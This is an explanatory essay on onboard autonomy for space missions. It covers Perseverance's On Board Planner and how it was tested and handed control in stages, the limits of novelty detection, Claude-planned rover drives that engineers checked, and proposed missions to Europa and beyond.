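As of 2021, missions still adopted autonomy only when they had no alternative, as when landing on Mars. Nesnas and colleagues write that "enhanced productivity does not fare well against a perceived increase in risk". Missions that compete for funding under a cost limit tend to reuse equipment and software that have already flown. Their designers plan around existing methods, so few ask for more autonomy. Some staff also fear losing their jobs or their control over the spacecraft. An autonomous mission would at first cost more to operate, so savings would come late.

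This pattern continued even after Remote Agent's successful test. Ron Garret, who had worked on Remote Agent, called it "a resounding technological success, but a political disaster" in the abstract of a 2012 talk, *The Remote Agent Experiment*. That is one participant's judgement, and ASE and AEGIS flew later, though with narrower tasks than running a whole deep-space probe.

### The limits that supporters accept

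Chien and Wagstaff both stressed that AI "has a long way to go", according to JPL, and Wagstaff expected people to keep giving high-level direction for the foreseeable future. Nesnas and colleagues say that onboard autonomy changes operators' role but does not remove them. The disagreement is about how much to delegate and how soon.

Francis, of the AEGIS team, was cautious about places that no spacecraft has visited, and told Popular Science that scientists needed to know much more about Europa's surface before they could develop a vision system that would work there. In 2021 the best images of Europa available for planning a landing had a resolution of 6 metres per pixel, so a car-sized boulder would not fill one pixel. Nobody knows whether AEGIS's method of finding rocks by their closed outlines would work on Europa's ice.

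This is a difficulty for Chien and Wagstaff's case. Chien has noted that a robot exploring the ocean under that ice might have to work for days, weeks or months without human input. Autonomy is most needed where its designers have the least information. Novelty detection might help, but Francis said methods for recognising and classifying unfamiliar things still needed development.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Science in Space*, suggest dividing decisions by how long they can wait. The spacecraft would act alone when an opportunity is about to pass, but could still pause or consult people. Under this rule, a probe could turn its camera towards a plume without asking, but a rover would wait for the scientists before drilling into a rare rock, because drilling would destroy part of the evidence.

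## Where the two sides part, and the evidence on each point

Since October 2023, software called the On Board Planner (OBP) has scheduled the Perseverance rover's daily activities on Mars. No earlier onboard planner had run a spacecraft as complex or expensive, so OBP provides the best evidence yet on whether delegating decisions to software is worth the trouble and risk. It provides much less evidence on whether software can recognise things it wasn't programmed to look for.

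### Does delegation pay?

Until the switch, Perseverance followed a fixed timetable, as earlier Mars rovers had. Planners on Earth decided when each activity would start, when the rover would nap and when its motors would be heated, and they allowed spare time and energy in case their forecasts were wrong. Parjan and Gaines report in *In OBP We Trust* that this caution left time unused on Curiosity, whose activities took on average 28% less time than allotted.

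With OBP, planners send up a list of activities instead. Each has a priority, an expected duration, a time window in which it may run and any conditions, such as waiting for a drive to finish. OBP takes the activities in order of priority and schedules each for a time when the rover will have enough charge and can warm the equipment the activity needs. It makes a new schedule when the rover wakes up, about every hour while the rover is awake, and whenever an activity fails or ends well before or after its expected time. Between schedules, a second program starts the next activity early if the rover is ready, or delays it if not.

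Suppose planners allow 60 minutes for a drive, followed by 30 minutes of photographs and a nap, and the drive takes only 45 minutes:

| Time | Fixed timetable | On Board Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Drive starts | Drive starts |
| 10:45 | Drive ends and rover waits | Drive ends and OBP revises the schedule |
| 10:46 | Rover waits | Photographs start |
| 11:00 | Photographs start | Photographs continue |
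| 11:16 | Photographs continue | Rover goes to sleep |
| 11:30 | Rover goes to sleep | Rover sleeps |

In this hypothetical example, the rover sleeps 14 minutes longer, which matters because Perseverance uses power faster than its generator supplies it whenever it is awake. If the drive runs late instead, it can use time saved by other activities, so planners don't have to give every activity its own large margin.

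OBP does not backtrack, so once it has scheduled an activity, it does not move that activity to make room for another. Suppose the rover has a free hour at 10:00 and another at 11:00. The most important activity could use either, and a lesser one could use only the first. If OBP schedules the important activity at 10:00, it leaves out the lesser one, even though moving the important activity to 11:00 would fit both in. A planner that backtracked could make that change, but it would need more computing time on a slow processor that also runs the rest of the rover. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*, explain that avoiding backtracking keeps each run to an estimated 30 seconds or less. Remote Agent had needed 50 to 90 minutes.

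Chien (2026), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, reports that by December 2025 OBP had run more than 400 plans over more than 700 sols, revising the schedule 16 times a day on average. In that time the rover carried out over 12,000 activities, drove more than 20 kilometres and took over 100,000 images. These totals show that the planner works, but not how much the rover would have done without it.

Some individual cases come closer to showing a gain. In late 2023 the rover had to reach a parking spot before the Sun came between Earth and Mars and interrupted communication. It drove 70 metres further than planners predicted, which freed a sol for other work. Scientists can mark an activity as optional, which means it runs only if time and power are left over. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) describes an informal analysis of more than 300 sols in which 96% of optional activities ran successfully,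 adding about 7.7% to the rover's other activities.

Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (October 2026) reported a larger gain, of more than 10% in science productivity. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted and what they compared it with. Chien's 7.7% counts a short weather reading and a long series of images as one activity each. It also excludes the sols that the mission no longer has to spend recharging the battery, which Chien considers a more valuable gain. Any percentage also depends on an estimate of what would have happened without OBP, because the rover can't repeat the same sol with and without it. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, say only that idle time has fallen "significantly".

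JPL began developing the system in 2016 and hoped to use it within 90 days of landing, but OBP did not take over until more than two and a half years after landing. In the first months, the rover had to discard about 20% of the energy it saved because its battery was full. Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*, adds that forecasts on the ground were still too pessimistic for planners to use all the savings. The daily planning shift averaged 6.5 hours, against a goal of five. The evidence that OBP made the rover more productive is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduced work on Earth.

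OBP also makes only some of the decisions that Chien and Wagstaff wanted to move on board. Waldram's team told the mission's scientists that the software would adjust the timing of their activities but the scientists would control the content. OBP is good evidence for onboard planning and scheduling, but AEGIS is still the better test of software that chooses what to observe.

### Can operators trust it?

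Nobody on Earth reviews OBP's revised schedules before the rover acts on them, so JPL had to build confidence in OBP in advance. Formal testing began in October 2021, and engineers did most of the software tests for the first release in spring 2022, when the rover had been working on Mars for over a year. They mostly tested one function at a time, such as heating a motor or going to sleep. In one test, Parjan and Gaines arranged five activities in a chain and made the first one fail. OBP correctly dropped the activity that depended on the first one's success, and the two after it still ran. A rover needs this behaviour so that one failure does not waste the rest of the sol.

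The team also tested OBP on plans that Perseverance had already carried out. By early 2025 the engineers had completed 182 test cases and opened 59 problem reports. Heating caused several of the most serious problems, because OBP had to use temperature tables to work out how long to warm each part, sometimes while the rover slept. The engineers fixed some faults in the software and avoided others by giving operators a new rule.

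The testers dropped a planned series of randomised trials because they could use data from hundreds of real sols instead. Reich and Chien say such trials would have been critical if OBP had been in charge from landing. This limits what the Mars experience can prove, because the first lander on Europa would have no data from earlier sols.

JPL then handed over control in stages:

| Date | What OBP did |
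|---|---|
| May to July 2023 | Ran Perseverance for about 30 minutes with dummy activities, then through radio sessions and sleep, then for a whole sol with real work |
| August 2023 | Ran the rover's twin on Earth while the mission team rehearsed its new way of working |
| From 5 October 2023 | Ran Perseverance day to day, changing when activities started but not their order |
| By March 2025 | Could also reorder activities, start drives earlier and add optional activities |

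More than 150 staff took a training course before the switch. For the first six months or so, the team included an OBP specialist, who helped colleagues write plans and understand what the rover had done with them. Some functions never went into use, including one that would have planned around limits on data. Waldram says the benefit of each did not justify the work of testing and preparing it.

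Planners also restrict OBP for equipment that cannot tolerate flexible timing. They have to keep the rover awake during some work with the sample-handling arm, because switching the heater on and off puts extra load on the arm. SHERLOC, an instrument used to look for organic compounds, has a narrow range of safe temperatures and is poorly suited to flexible heating. Yet Chien credits OBP with better SHERLOC measurements, because the rover can start heating later on a warm day and avoid overshooting the ideal temperature. SHERLOC's limits and Chien's claim are compatible if planners allow some flexibility but limit it tightly.

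From October 2023 to March 2025, the mission filed 159 reports of unexpected incidents, and Waldram counted 25 as related to OBP. Most of the 25 came from problems that people caught on the ground, and only one or two involved faults in OBP itself. In one, an activity was left out of the schedule. In another, an unusual way of starting a plan exposed a flaw, and the rover rejected the plan. None led the mission to give up OBP. The mission had returned to fixed timetables only while the Sun blocked communication and during a software update.

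JPL staff built OBP and wrote these accounts, so their praise deserves some caution. The mission team's decision to keep using it is stronger evidence, because they could have gone back to the old method and had a multi-billion-dollar rover to lose. By contrast, the participants in Castano and colleagues' trial of planning tools had no real spacecraft at stake. David Lehman's worry about testing remains. JPL responded with about two years of tests and rehearsals, and left out functions that would have cost too much to check.

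Engineers have loosened the limits on Perseverance's self-driving software in a similar way. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Roving on the Edge*, report that by December 2025 the rover had driven 42.3 kilometres, more than 90% of it autonomously. Their breakdown by driving mode puts about 75% in the mode where the rover steers around hazards itself. At landing, engineers limited self-driving to slopes of up to 16 degrees. After steep, rocky ground prevented self-driving for two months in spring 2024, they ran simulations and raised the limit. A software update in August 2025 added more driving features, but some stayed switched off because engineers could not finish testing them after the test rover on Earth lost wheel motors to another experiment.

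The two rover drives that Anthropic's Claude models planned on Earth in December 2025 depended on people checking the plans. According to the space news outlet Payload, Claude wrote the commands in the rover's own markup language and built the path in 10-metre segments, revising it several times. Engineers then made minor changes, using images that Claude had not seen. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes a check that modelled more than 500,000 variables to predict the rover's positions and any hazards before JPL sent the commands.

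This was AI planning on the ground, not onboard autonomy. The drives show that Claude can draft a usable route for experts to correct, which may save considerable labour. The engineers expect route planning to take half as long, an estimate based on a demonstration of two drives.

### Can it notice what nobody anticipated?

OBP reacts to familiar kinds of surprises, such as a drive that ends early, while novelty detection is supposed to deal with unfamiliar ones. Wagstaff's two ways of building a "model of normality", in advance or on site, have different weaknesses.

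Suppose scientists build a model in advance from Martian rocks, which have an average brightness of 100 and a standard deviation of 5. They send it to Europa, where ordinary ice has a brightness of 180 and a rare dark deposit has a brightness of 140. The deposit is 8 standard deviations from the Martian average, but the ice is 16. Software using this model would rank the ordinary ice as more unusual and send pictures of it first.

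A model learned on site would do better once it had seen enough ice. If the ice averages 180 with a standard deviation of 10, the deposit scores 4 and stands out. But such a model also treats whatever is common as normal. If dark deposits covered 30% of the surface, the overall average would fall to 168 and the standard deviation would rise to about 21, so the deposit would score only 1.3. The software would therefore give low scores to widespread salts from the ocean below, even though they might be the most important thing on the surface.

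Even a correct high score may point to nothing important, as with the drill holes in the Curiosity test images. A high score may also come from an equipment fault. Maimone and colleagues used one of Perseverance's extra processors to run a program that works out the rover's position from images. The program gave slightly different positions when it was rerun on the same images, and the team traced the differences to at least 46 unreliable memory cells. Running a program twice can expose a random fault like this, but it can't show whether a genuine oddity deserves a scientist's time, which depends on what the scientist is trying to find out. Conversely, a mineral that matters for its chemistry may look just like its neighbours in a photograph.

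Spacecraft have made little use of novelty detection. Chien's 2025 talk lists four autonomous systems on Perseverance: OBP, AEGIS, the self-driving software and a program that helps choose where the PIXL instrument measures a rock's chemistry for longer. All four work from goals or rules that people set. IPEX came closer to novelty detection when it picked out visually striking regions in images taken from orbit, but the images were of Earth, where scientists already know what is there.

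The rover was running under OBP in July 2024 when it drilled a sample from Cheyava Falls, a rock with features that might be signs of ancient microbial life. Chien counts this among the discoveries made under OBP, but OBP only scheduled work that the scientists had specified. The find shows that onboard scheduling can support an important discovery, but it is not evidence that software would have chosen the rock.

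### The future missions

Chien and Wagstaff also discussed future missions far beyond Mars. Their first example, onboard plume detection at Europa, has not flown. Researchers have tested plume detectors on Earth with archived images, mostly for use at comets. Europa Clipper launched in October 2024 and should reach Jupiter in 2030. In 2025, Chien described JPL's upcoming AI work without mentioning a plume detector for Clipper, which is weak evidence that the mission has not adopted one. Clipper could still photograph a plume by chance, but without onboard detection, a planned follow-up observation would probably have to wait for a later flyby.

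JPL has tested robots for ocean worlds on glaciers. In 2022 it took a prototype for its Europa Lander concept to the Matanuska Glacier in Alaska. The prototype used decision-theoretic planning, which weights the value of an action by its chance of success. If one sample is worth 10 points and has a 50% chance of success, its expected value is 5. A sample worth 6 points with a 90% chance has an expected value of 5.4, so the software would try that one first. This suits a lander whose battery limits how many failed attempts it can make, but people still have to decide what each sample is worth. JPL also tested EELS, a snake-like robot that might one day explore Saturn's moon Enceladus, on the Athabasca Glacier in Canada in 2022 and 2023. Glacier tests can show whether a robot works on ice, but not whether it would withstand Europa's radiation or work on a surface that nobody has seen up close.

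Cooperating vehicles are further along. CADRE is a team of small JPL rovers that will divide the exploration of a patch of the Moon among themselves, without separate commands from Earth for each rover. Their planning software, Mexec, ran on a small satellite called ASTERIA for about two weeks in September 2019. Reich and Chien listed CADRE's flight for 2025, but the rovers did not launch that year and had worked together only on Earth. Satellites have already begun cooperating in space. FAME, a three-year demonstration that may include up to 50 spacecraft and other assets, made its first flights in autumn 2024. In FAME, one satellite's detection can prompt another to observe the same place.

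Probes to Alpha Centauri have only been proposed. Some designs assume a fifth of the speed of light, at which a probe would cover the distance between the Earth and the Sun in about 42 minutes. The probe would wait nearly nine years for a reply from Earth, so it would have to choose its own observations or follow a list written before launch.
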